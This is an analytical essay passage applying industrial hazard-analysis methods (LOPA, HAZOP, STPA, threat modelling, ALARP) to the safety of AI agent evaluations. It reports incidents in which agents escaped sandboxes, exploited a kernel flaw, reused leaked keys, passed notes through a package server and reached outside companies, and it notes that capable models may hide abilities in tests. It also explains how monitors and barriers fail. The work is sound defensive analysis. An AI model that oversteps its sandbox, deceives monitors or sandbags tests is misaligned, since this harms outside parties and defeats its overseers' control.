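The main objection to using LOPA for agents is that an agent that gets past one barrier can use what it has gained to study the next. In a plant, a cooling failure does not change the chance that the relief valve sticks. For an agent, the analyst needs the probability that the second barrier fails given that the same agent has already beaten the first, and no tables of these probabilities exist.

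Repeated attempts alone can invalidate the calculation. Suppose two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing against a single attempt, and all attempts are independent. An agent that tries each barrier once has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both. If it makes 100 different attempts at each, it has a 63% chance of beating each barrier and a 40% chance of beating both.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. A network rule usually either has a hole that the agent can find or doesn't, and the same hole is there in every run. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 should work in about 99 of 100 emergencies. But if one in 100 sandboxes has a hole that a certain model can find, a laboratory with a bad sandbox may see repeated escapes, and the average over all sandboxes won't reflect its risk. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Plants have them too, in software and in design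 mistakes, and Chambers and Pearson found that most fuel-storage studies did not deal with them adequately in control systems.

The PFD also depends on the attacker, so a value measured against one model may be wrong for its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. Tests of the same model can also give different results. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in Anthropic's sandbox test, but Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low severity, but in a LOPA it would still rule out an initiating frequency of zero.

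OpenAI draws a different lesson from its own incident, arguing that safeguards should be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a group of agents would have to get around all of them simultaneously. Independence helps, but in July the agents got around the barriers one at a time over several days, and later agents reused keys and code that earlier ones had left behind. A laboratory comes closer to forcing agents to get around every safeguard at once if it destroys each environment after a run and replaces every password and key, so that no agent starts from another's progress.

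The objection has a limit, though, because an agent's search can be noticed. Unlike a stuck valve, which gives no warning, an agent that makes 100 attempts gives a monitor 100 chances to notice. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, the agent's chance of going unnoticed is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. But this again assumes independence, and a monitor that misinterprets what the agent is doing may miss every attempt for the same reason, as Anthropic's did when it accepted Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated. Noticing is also useful only if it leads someone to stop the run.

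### Which safeguards still earn credit

Plant standards offer a sensible precedent for handling barriers whose reliability nobody can demonstrate. Under the standard they use, fuel companies cannot claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for an ordinary control system, even when a detailed calculation gives a lower figure. A laboratory could adopt a similar cap and credit any barrier that an agent can attack with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

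| Safeguard | Credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical disconnection | More than a factor of ten, for accidents that need a connection | Staff have checked for shared services, wireless links and other indirect routes |
| Second network block | Up to a factor of ten | It has its own software, administrator and address list, and it held in a test with the first block open |
| Live monitor | Up to a factor of ten | It stops the run automatically, works at full load and is out of the agent's reach |
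| Model training | None as a layer | The laboratory measures its effect on the rate of attempts |
| Prompts | None as a layer | The laboratory measures their effect on the rate of attempts |

**Physical disconnection** deserves the most credit because it leaves the agent nothing to outwit. It can still fail, usually because a person reconnects something or a machine inside has its own link to the outside, as OpenAI's package server did. It also deserves credit only for accidents that need an outside connection. It gets no credit for accidents in which the agent damages other machines on the same isolated network or alters files that a researcher later carries out.

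A second network block gets credit only for the failures it doesn't share with the first. Two firewalls that read the same list of permitted addresses count as one layer. Two containers on the same machine also count as one layer if the threat is a flaw in the operating system's kernel, the core program they share. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted an attack on a publicly known kernel flaw and took control of the machine running a container. As part of its reforms, OpenAI has put one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the wider cluster of machines, with technical measures to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits. The design is right, but the layers are independent only if an agent with full control of the sandbox layer still can't change the cluster layer.

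The case for a live monitor is stronger than its cap suggests, but the evidence is preliminary. OpenAI tested its coding product's review system, in which another model checks risky actions, on a set of runs from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. An attack takes many actions, so the monitor can miss some and still catch it. In production, the system blocks an action or asks the user to confirm it, but an unattended evaluation may have no user to ask, so the laboratory has to decide beforehand that a flag ends the run. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which can be as simple as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. These can catch an agent even when nobody has foreseen its method.

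Model training is the hardest entry to accept, because it can make a very large difference. It is left out for the same reason as Company G's factor for staff training. An operator's error rate already reflects the operator's training, so claiming the training separately counts it twice. A model's training likewise affects how often the model attempts something it shouldn't. If a laboratory has measured that rate with the trained model, the formula already includes the benefit.

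Prompts work in the same way. OpenAI's production instructions and software cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests, and the explicit prohibition in UK AISI's replay cut attacks about eightfold. Both safeguards are worth having, but it wouldn't be safe to assume the same reductions for another model or task.

If a laboratory applied OpenAI's hundredfold cut to UK AISI's 8.2%, it would still expect about eight runs with incidents in 10,000. The instructions also act on the same model whose judgement is in doubt, so a prompt about real companies may fail if the agent convinces itself that a real company is part of the exercise. A laboratory should use good instructions wherever the measurement allows, but design the barriers as if the agent will ignore the instructions.

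### LOPA as a test of independence

The example is a study of 1,000 runs in which the accident is an agent attacking a real outside system. The study has two network blocks and a live monitor, each with a PFD of 0.1. The calculation uses both published rates, which makes it a crude version of the sensitivity test that 14 of the 15 Buncefield studies lacked.

| Design | Expected accidents at UK AISI's rate | Expected accidents at Anthropic's rate |
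|---|---|---|
| Two independent blocks and a monitor | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| The blocks share an address list, so they count as one | 0.8 | 0.0004 |

If the laboratory tolerates 0.001 accidents per study, both designs fail by a wide margin at UK AISI's rate and both pass at Anthropic's. The laboratory can't use the formula to decide whether to go ahead, because the result depends almost entirely on an input that nobody knows to within a factor of 1,000. Showing a safety committee only one column would mislead it.

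The comparison between the rows is much more reliable. Sharing an address list makes the study ten times as dangerous in both columns, because the rate of attempts is the same in both designs and cancels out. A different assumed PFD would change the exact factor but not which design is more dangerous. A laboratory can therefore use LOPA to compare two versions of an experiment, or to decide which repair to make first, even when it doesn't trust the initiating frequency. This fits the ASSURANCE results, in which teams that disagreed widely about frequencies mostly agreed about the ranking.

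Defenders of LOPA can argue that its rules are useful even without numbers. The analyst writes down one accident, lists the safeguards meant to prevent it, and crosses out any that share a part with the cause or with another safeguard. For OpenAI's evaluation in July, the accident would be "an agent attacks an outside company" and the safeguards would be the containers, the network rules and the security tool. If the agent controls the package server, it can send traffic out without escaping its container or breaking the network rules, so the analyst crosses out both. The remaining safeguard, the security tool, detects intrusions but depends on staff to stop the run. Ten days before the evaluation resumed, the tool had raised an alert and staff had let the run continue. An analyst would have struggled to justify giving the tool any credit, and without it there would have been no layers of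 protection left.

This exercise takes an hour or two, and OpenAI staff collectively knew enough on 7 July to have done it. The analyst only has to assume that one component has failed and check what protection remains, without estimating how clever the agents are.

The Buncefield studies partly support this argument. Despite the poor data, 11 of the 15 recommended new or better automatic protection against overfilling, which Chambers and colleagues thought was a good position given the problems they had found. But bad numbers are most dangerous when they lead a company to stop adding protection, and three studies concluded that the existing equipment already met the target. One of them came from the company that had confused its units, though that company later decided to install a more reliable system.

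Leaving out the numbers altogether also has a drawback. The ASSURANCE team that only counted barriers ranked the truck accident very differently from everyone else. A laboratory that reports "three independent layers" could make the opposite mistake if each layer is a setting that a capable agent can change in minutes. After crossing out the shared safeguards, the analyst still has to ask what evidence there is that each remaining one would hold, who tested it, and against which model. A rough grade such as "strong", "weak" or "untested" is enough for that, and is harder to mistake for a measurement than a figure such as 0.01.

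When analysts check whether safeguards are independent, they can only check for connections they know about. Two network blocks from different makers may contain the same open-source component, or one engineer's account may control both. Analysts should trace each safeguard back to its software, power supply, passwords and operators, and give no credit for any safeguard they can't fully trace.

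## STPA and security reviews as alternatives

LOPA gives little credit to a safeguard that depends on somebody's decision, but it doesn't help a team work out how that decision could go wrong. When OpenAI's security tool raised its alert on 27 June, every part of the alarm system worked and the alert reached the staff on call, but they let the evaluation continue.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it on the theory that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. In *STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson contrasts it with older techniques designed to prevent accidents caused by failed components.

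### Four steps and a stop command

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The decision to stop an evaluation after an alert is a small enough example to illustrate all four.

In STPA, the team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the states of the whole system, called hazards, that could lead to them. Here the loss is damage to an outside company, and the hazard is that agents keep running while they have access beyond the test's scope.

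The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A monitor reads the agents' actions and sends alerts to a responder on call. The responder can send a stop command to the program that launches the runs, and a research lead decides when the runs may restart. The responder and the lead each act on their own understanding of what the agents are doing, which may be wrong or out of date.

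In the third step, the team considers four ways each command could be unsafe. In the fourth, it looks for the causes. The table shows both steps for the stop command.

| Unsafe command | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agents keep their access to outside systems | The responder thinks hacking alerts are normal in a hacking test |
| Wrongly given | The responder stops one run, and other agents continue with what it shared | The alert names only the run that triggered it |
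| Given too late | Agents have already entered an outside system | The responder needs approval from a manager who is asleep |
| Ended too soon | The runs restart while the route out is still open | The research lead knows about the repair but not about earlier warnings |

A stop command can also be correct and have no effect. Suppose the launch program restarts any run that ends early, so that a crash doesn't waste a day's work. The responder stops the runs and leaves, unaware that the launch program has started them again. Both functions worked as designed, but together they created a hazard. The remedy is feedback, such as a count of running agents that the responder must see fall to zero and stay there.

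The six-node HAZOP worksheet came close to this. One row covered a launch program that restarts failed runs, but the consequence it listed was too many agents. Another covered a late monitor, but the delay it described was in reading the logs. Neither row would necessarily lead a team to ask what happens to a stop command after somebody sends it. The worksheet also had no node for the responder or the research lead, because HAZOP teams usually work from a drawing of equipment. A team could add a node called "responder", with the intention "stop all runs within ten minutes of a serious alert", and the guide words would then produce most of the table above, but STPA makes it much harder to leave that node out in the first place.

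### Three applications to AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to secret code. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the company wants to prevent a leak. Mylius started from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

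In one of the resulting scenarios, the staff responsible for safeguards detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company wants an urgent project finished and they lack the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nobody notices because nothing checks the result. In a third, an agent persuades a human reviewer to approve bad work. In the last, the agent uses ordinary file storage to pass information between tasks that the designers meant to separate.

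Mylius described that last hazard almost a year before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes on a package server. This is better evidence for STPA than a worksheet written after an incident, but it doesn't show that STPA was necessary. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Applying the guide word "other than" to a results store identifies much the same hazard.

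Mylius cites a pilot study at Google to indicate how much work STPA takes. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate is a judgement made in hindsight. If "part-time" means half-time, the pilot took about 800 person-hours, which is within the range given earlier for a large HAZOP.

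*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help safety staff find AI-specific causes in the fourth step of STPA. STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA. The prompts cover a simple arrangement of a controller and the process it controls, and the paper applies them to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper does not fully address systems with several agents, so the prompts would need more work before a team could use them on something like OpenAI's evaluation. It also sets aside whether a model has the right goals and whether anyone should build a more capable one.

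The broadest of the three studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), uses STPA and two related methods to analyse a coding agent at an imaginary AI company. The description of the company was put together from real AI companies' public documents.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in a written plan before anyone examines the working system. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points in the companies' published plans. For example, the plans mention an authority to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it, although they do name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit. The companies may have settled this internally, but outsiders can't check whether they have.

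The researchers found the late stop command again when they used STPA. The command may come late because a responder who recognises the danger has to wait for approval, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. OpenAI had reported a 30-minute delay before its monitor reviewed internal coding work, during which an agent can do a great deal.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for accidents in which ordinary variations add up and nothing fails at all. Carlucci and colleagues describe four such patterns:

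- Staff loosen several controls over months, each time for a sensible reason, until all of them are weak together.
- The company installs a new model while its monitors are still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard against which people judge its later code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before the code and then looks for confirmation of it.

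This study came out in June 2026, before the July incidents became public, and two of its patterns fit those incidents well. UK AISI kept its old judgement about internet access as models became more capable, and Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's account of its own actions. However, someone who searches a long list after an accident will usually find a match. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their findings, and they used language models to suggest some of them. They describe the findings as candidates and the list as incomplete.

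### Was it right to set HAZOP aside?

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP but rejected it because they think it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent and does not suit adversarial dynamics, in which something works against the controls.

The first reason is fairly good for their own case, because a coding agent used throughout a company touches hundreds of systems and its purpose changes from one task to the next. It is much weaker for an evaluation, because somebody builds the test environment for a single purpose and can say in a sentence what each part is for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes a similar point about HAZOP and related methods, which engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems. The containers, accounts and network rules in an evaluation are close to bounded and predictable, even though the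 model is neither.

The second reason also counts against their chosen methods. They acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, and that an agent which deliberately adapted to avoid monitoring would break this assumption. STPA can include an untrusted agent, as in Mylius's study, but none of its four steps involves working out what a clever opponent would try next. A HAZOP team can find that a network rule lets too much through without assuming an opponent.

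They have a better argument against fault trees and similar methods, which assume a clear triggering event, but a gradual loss of control may not have one. A HAZOP team that compares a design with its intention in March can also miss 30 small exceptions that staff grant between April and September. FRAM, or a regular count of exceptions, would be more likely to reveal them.

Other researchers have kept HAZOP and changed the guide words. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a 90-minute exercise to test whether the person deciding about an AI system understands it. Without automated help, the decision-maker applies the guide words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if", and looks for objections nobody has recorded. "Assumed" would have been a useful guide word for Anthropic and Irregular, since the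 prompt stated there was no internet access and neither company had checked. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* traces the use of HAZOP on computers back to 1992 and describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and explain than STPA.

### HAZOP and STPA on the same system

According to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), Leveson and Thomas state in their handbook that in every comparison STPA has found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more, with less effort, but they give no direct references for this.

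Their own comparison was less one-sided. It covered a planned system of driverless vehicles that carry shipping containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers did an STPA and two did a HAZOP, working from the same description and at a similar level of detail. The two studies took about the same time and identified mostly similar scenarios, many of them about commands that arrive late or in the wrong order. This overlap makes sense because STPA's four ways for a command to be unsafe are close to HAZOP's guide words "no", "other than", "early" and "late".

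HAZOP and STPA differed in what they take for granted. HAZOP gave little help in noticing a dangerous intention, a criticism Baybutt also made. In STPA, the team also asks whether a correct command had its effect, which a HAZOP team may overlook. But STPA required much more knowledge of the method, while HAZOP participants can learn what a deviation is in a few minutes and let the leader do the rest.

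A comparison by five researchers on one system is not much evidence. The teams exchanged some ideas at the start, and they judged the methods by their own experience rather than by counting scenarios. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) compared four methods on a car's automatic emergency brake, but it assessed how applicable they were, not how many hazards each one missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that it is hard to tell whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard, and the necessary studies are difficult to run.

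AI laboratories could test HAZOP against STPA more easily than chemical companies could, because a test environment, unlike a refinery, can be copied in minutes. A laboratory could plant 20 faults in a copy, give a HAZOP team and an STPA team the same drawing and number of hours, and count the faults each team finds. Some of the faults should be in procedures, such as a night shift on which nobody has the authority to stop a run, because otherwise HAZOP would have an unfair advantage. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but it would still be better evidence than anything now available.

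STPA also depends on how well people do it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit, which came about partly by luck, of a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented and experienced, but the project was not producing the expected results. Using a language model for the analysis adds hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and lists several, including a report that goes out with unresolved errors and a tampered description that steers the analysis. If agents can write to shared storage, the review team should keep its drawings elsewhere.

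### Methods that assume an opponent

Security engineers assume that someone is trying to get in. Several of their methods closely resemble plant hazard analysis, and the simplest is to go through a finished HAZOP again. For each row, the team asks whether an attacker could bring about the cause through a computer, and whether the same attacker could disable every safeguard listed. If both answers are yes, the plant needs either a safeguard that no computer can reach, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, or much better protection for one it already has.

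In the earlier worksheet, removing the package mirror's upload function serves the same purpose as the relief valve, because any password an agent found would then be of no use to it.

IEC 62443-3-2 is an international standard for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers divide the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. They estimate the worst consequence of an attack on each zone and set a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. In an agent evaluation, testers are often trying to measure the attacker's skill. Since two models have now solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a laboratory that tests such models should assume level 4 without waiting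 for its own result.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team using the method chooses a handful of events that the organisation could not tolerate and traces everything each event depends on. The team then plans how a skilled opponent would cause each event, and changes the design so that the attack cannot cause it. The method assumes that the opponent will get into the network. An AI laboratory might choose the events "an agent attacks an outside company" and "an agent copies an unreleased model". The team can study each event closely because the list is short, but it does not examine events left off the list.

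Software companies use threat modelling. In a common version, the team draws a diagram of how data moves and marks every point where it passes between parts of the system with different levels of trust. At each point the team considers six kinds of attack, which work like guide words: pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, denying an action afterwards, revealing secrets, blocking a service, and gaining extra permissions. Most threat models place the attacker outside the system, so a team that borrows one for an evaluation has to redraw it with the attacker inside.

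HAZOP usually treats two simultaneous failures as unlikely. Security reviews correct this by assuming an opponent, but they can miss hazards that don't involve an attack. Anthropic's agents reached real companies through a connection that two organisations had each misunderstood, without having to get past any defences. OpenAI's agents were much more likely to join the message board when they had tasks that no model had solved, and a security team focused on attacks might never ask whether a task has a solution.

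The nuclear industry has tried combining methods. *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* (Williams and Clark) reports that research for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, concluded that no single existing method could deal with all the hazards of digital controls. The researchers therefore put the unsafe commands from an STPA into a fault tree.

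Williams and Clark demonstrated this on a small laboratory rig with a pump, a valve and a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for "the tank drains" had seven basic events, and the combined one had 30. They found 176 combinations of events that would drain the tank, of which 12 involved only hardware failures, 68 mixed hardware failures with wrong commands, and 96 involved only wrong commands. (Their text also gives this last figure as 120, but only 96 fits the total.) These counts don't measure how likely each combination is. In 18 cases, a single digital device could issue every wrong command needed, so what looked like two failures was really one. OpenAI's package server was the same kind of weak point.

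### Choosing between them

| Method | Starting point | Treatment of intent | Treatment of organisations | Effort | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A drawing and the purpose of each part | Ignores who or what causes a deviation | Only if the team adds people as nodes | 100 to 260 person-hours for a small study | Long industrial record; probably finds well over half of serious scenarios in familiar systems |
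| STPA | Losses and a diagram of commands | Can include an untrusted agent, but doesn't plan its attack | Central | Similar to HAZOP in one comparison; perhaps 800 person-hours at Google | Case studies; mostly the same scenarios as HAZOP in one small comparison |
| Security pass through a HAZOP | A finished worksheet | Assumes an attacker | As in the HAZOP | A few extra hours for a small study | Limited by what the HAZOP found |
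| IEC 62443-3-2 | Zones and connections | Grades attackers by skill and resources | Assigns responsibilities, but concentrates on equipment | Grows with the number of zones | Mainly professional experience |
| Idaho's method | A few intolerable events | Plans the attack in detail | Includes suppliers and staff whom an attacker could exploit | High for each event | Mainly professional experience |
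| Software threat modelling | A diagram of data flows | Assumes an attacker | Usually little | Hours to days for each diagram | Wide use, but little measurement of what it misses |

A laboratory that has done the six-node HAZOP could add the most useful parts of STPA and a security review in little extra time. If it applies STPA to five commands (start, stop, restart, grant access and approve a change), asking four questions about each takes five hours at 15 minutes per question. Checking the worksheet's 84 or so meaningful rows for security takes about another four hours at three minutes each. With six people, the total is about 54 person-hours, a fifth of the upper estimate for a small HAZOP. For an agent that works throughout a company, STPA would be the better starting point, because the commands and responsibilities are easier to draw than the equipment.

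### Dangers that nobody listed

All these methods produce a list, which may omit the most important danger. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection to the published safety plans of five AI companies. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but write in a personal capacity. They argue that a company can gather the best experts, list every plausible danger and still have a plan that is incomplete "in potentially fatal ways". They expect a system that may surpass its makers to cause some outcomes that nobody could have anticipated.

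Gaps in a hazard analysis matter more when an AI agent searches for them. Suppose a test environment has 100 ways out, and the team closes 99. If escapes were random and each route equally likely, this would prevent 99% of them. But an agent that keeps trying may find the last route. Collman and colleagues therefore warn that a defence covering 99% of possible attacks may succeed only 1% of the time. A long list of hazards can also create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that catalogues of AI risks may seem more complete than they are.

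Collman and colleagues also provide the basis for a reply when they write that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important and make allowances for it. They complain that AI companies do not. A laboratory can make two such allowances in an evaluation without needing a longer list.

One is a margin, which is protection that works however the accident or attack happens. A strict limit on batch size reduces the injury from an explosion that nobody predicted, and using a machine with no outside connection and nothing valuable on it reduces the harm from an unforeseen attack. In the earlier example of a team that found 90 of 100 scenarios, 19% of the original risk remained. A margin that cut the risk from every scenario tenfold, whether or not the team had listed it, would bring that down to 1.9%.

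The other way to allow for an incomplete list is to scale up the experiment in stages and stop at any surprise. Collman and colleagues describe a similar practice in the petroleum industry, where investigators use accidents and near misses to identify previously unknown risks. OpenAI had such surprises in May and June. An incomplete list would have done less harm if OpenAI had paused after each one and added a row to the worksheet.

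They also want companies to estimate the risk from what they have missed, even if the number is a guess. Carlucci and colleagues declined to estimate likelihoods from public information because the numbers would look better founded than they were. For an evaluation, a rough figure is useful if later evidence could show it to be wrong. If the team writes that its list probably covers nine-tenths of the ways an agent might misbehave, but three of the first four incidents aren't on it, the team should stop trusting the list.

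The reply holds only if the margin is large enough, and to set the margin the laboratory has to know roughly how bad the worst case could be. It can know this for a disconnected machine that holds nothing the laboratory would mind losing, but nobody knows it for a system far more capable than the people overseeing it, which is the case that worries Collman and colleagues most. They also expect highly capable models to hide their abilities in tests, in which case a series of early stages without incident would be weak evidence about the next one.

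## Weighing what an experiment can teach against the harm it can do

A laboratory may know how bad the worst case could be and still not know whether the experiment is worth running. HAZOP and LOPA cannot settle that, because neither method accounts for what an experiment would teach. Suppose a laboratory plans two studies with the same model, the same sandbox and the same number of runs. The results of one will determine which safeguards the company puts on a model it releases next month. The other will add a data point in support of a conclusion nobody doubts. A HAZOP team would fill in the same worksheet for both, and an analyst using LOPA would calculate the same accident frequency and compare it with the same tolerable level.

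A chemical company seldom has trouble weighing benefit against harm, because it has usually worked out what a product will earn long before the HAZOP team meets. Knowledge has no market price, so a laboratory needs another way to value it. British safety law, radiation protection and decision theory can each help with part of the problem.

### Tolerable risk and justified risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people*, published by the British regulator HSE in 2001, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefit, barring exceptional reasons. People tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps the risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. As a guideline, HSE puts the upper limit of the middle region at a 1 in 1,000 chance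 of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million a year for both.

The test of what is reasonably practicable comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under this test, a mine owner could leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

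In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a precaution if it is worth more than it costs, but under ALARP the company must adopt it even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before the company may reject the precaution. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions.

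A laboratory could use ALARP to decide how many precautions to take, counting delay and lost realism as part of the sacrifice. But the rule mostly presupposes that the activity will go ahead. When HSE considered nuclear power stations, it looked only at the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. HSE also rejects the idea that anyone may pursue an activity simply because measures exist to control it.

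Radiation protection deals with that question separately. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) first requires justification, which means that a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. ICRP's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* reserves optimisation, which means keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable, for situations that have already passed this test. Under the same principle, a laboratory couldn't justify a pointless AI experiment by showing that it was sandboxed, just as a hospital can't justify a pointless X-ray by showing that the dose was low.

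The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) asks only that the net benefit be positive. It says that searching for the best alternative is beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities. This standard is too lenient for AI experiments, because researchers could usually learn almost as much from a safer version.

### What a test is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much a result is expected to improve the decision that follows. If the company would do the same thing whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision.

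Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. If the model has it and the company uses weak safeguards, the harm costs, say, £100 million. Strong safeguards prevent the harm but cost £10 million whether or not the model has the capability, perhaps because they also block legitimate users.

The company can test the model on the open internet, which in this example always gives the right answer. It can also test offline, which catches 80% of dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm.

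| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No test, weak safeguards | 20% × 100 | 20 |
| No test, strong safeguards | 10 in every case | 10 |
| Offline test | 16% × 10 for the dangers it catches, plus 4% × 100 for those it misses | 5.6 |
| Open test | 20% × 10 | 2 |

Without a test, the company's best choice costs 10. The offline test saves 4.4 of that and the open test saves 8, so the open test is worth 3.6 more. If an incident on the open internet would cost 1,000, the company should prefer the open test only if it adds less than 0.36 percentage points to the chance of an incident (3.6 ÷ 1,000). Spread over 100 runs, that is about 0.0036% per run. This is slightly below the lower of the two published incident rates, which differ by a factor of 1,900.

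The example also shows how the three approaches can disagree. Suppose the open test adds half a percentage point to the chance of an incident, so the expected harm is 5. The open test still leaves the company better off by 3 than no test would, which satisfies ICRP's justification principle. But the offline test would leave it better off by 4.4.

ALARP is stricter than simply comparing the information lost with the harm prevented. Going offline is a precaution that sacrifices 3.6 of information. If a regulator required any precaution whose loss was up to three times the harm it prevented (a ratio chosen only for illustration), the company could use the open test only if it added less than 0.12 percentage points to the risk.

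These answers depend heavily on how good the offline test is. If it caught 95% of dangerous cases, its expected loss would fall to 2.9 and the open test would be worth only 0.9 more. The acceptable increase in the chance of an incident would then be 0.09 percentage points, a quarter of the original figure. A better simulation of the internet would therefore improve the company's decisions and give it less reason to run the test online.

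An offline test that caught only half of the dangerous cases would be worthless here. After a clean result, the model would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous (10 in 90). Weak safeguards would then cost about 11 on average, compared with 10 for strong ones, so the company would use strong safeguards whatever the test found. The open test would then be worth its full 8, which justifies an added risk of up to 0.8 percentage points. A worse alternative wouldn't raise that limit, because the company can always fall back on strong safeguards.

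The assumption that the open test is perfect favours going online. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they can't be sure that it lacks the ability. If the open test caught only 95% of dangerous cases, its advantage over the original offline test would shrink from 3.6 to 2.7.

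Nobody can measure most of these inputs, and a committee could choose them to get the answer it wants. The calculation still helps expose weak arguments, because somebody has to name the decision that depends on the test, say what the company would do after each result, and explain why an offline version isn't good enough. If the recommendation changes within the plausible range of an input, the committee should know that before it votes.

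When the likelihood of harm is too uncertain to estimate, HSE's method is to construct credible scenarios, from a likely worst case to the worst possible one, and make assumptions about how they would unfold. A laboratory could assume that an agent attacks an outside system and ask what it could reach from there, whom it could harm and how quickly staff could stop it. These questions concern facts about the network, which are easier to check than predictions about the model.

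### Less hazard in the experiment itself

Kletz's idea of inherently safer design can improve the balance between what an experiment teaches and the harm it can do, before anyone decides whether to run it. HSE puts avoiding a hazard above controlling it, and presses for inherently safer features where a failure would have serious consequences. As an example of the opposite, it cites the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, which it would not license in Britain. Under some conditions, the nuclear reaction in that reactor sped up when the cooling water turned to steam, which made the cooling problem worse.

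Agent evaluations can have a similar flaw, because an agent may try more dangerous approaches as it runs out of legitimate ones. Several changes to the experiment would reduce the hazard, but each has a drawback.

| Change | How it reduces the hazard | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents | Fewer attempts on each barrier, and less sharing of discoveries | Rare abilities may not appear, and testers learn little about cooperation |
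| Local copies of resources | The agent needs no route to outside systems | The agent can't find material that the testers didn't think to copy |
| Solvable tasks | The agent always has a legitimate way to finish | Testers learn less about abilities beyond those of the people who checked the tasks |
| Weaker models first | Faults appear while the agent can do less with them | Very little if the stronger model follows, but the study takes longer |
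| Shorter runs | Less time to look for a way out | Testers underestimate a model that succeeds only after days of work |

How much testers lose by using fewer agents depends on what they want to know. If a model fails in all of 30 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. If it fails in all of 300, that limit falls to about 1%. Thirty runs are enough to show whether a model usually succeeds, but too few to show that it almost never does. If even one success in 100 attempts would be dangerous, the laboratory needs the larger study and should reduce the hazard in some way other than using fewer agents.

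A laboratory can often use its old records to estimate how many successful runs it would lose by replacing an agent's internet access with local copies of online material. Staff can review past runs in which an agent with internet access succeeded, and count how many used something the local copies would have lacked. If eight of ten needed only standard software packages, an offline test would probably have preserved most of the successes. The estimate may be too low for a newer model that makes better use of the internet, so the laboratory should repeat it for each new model.

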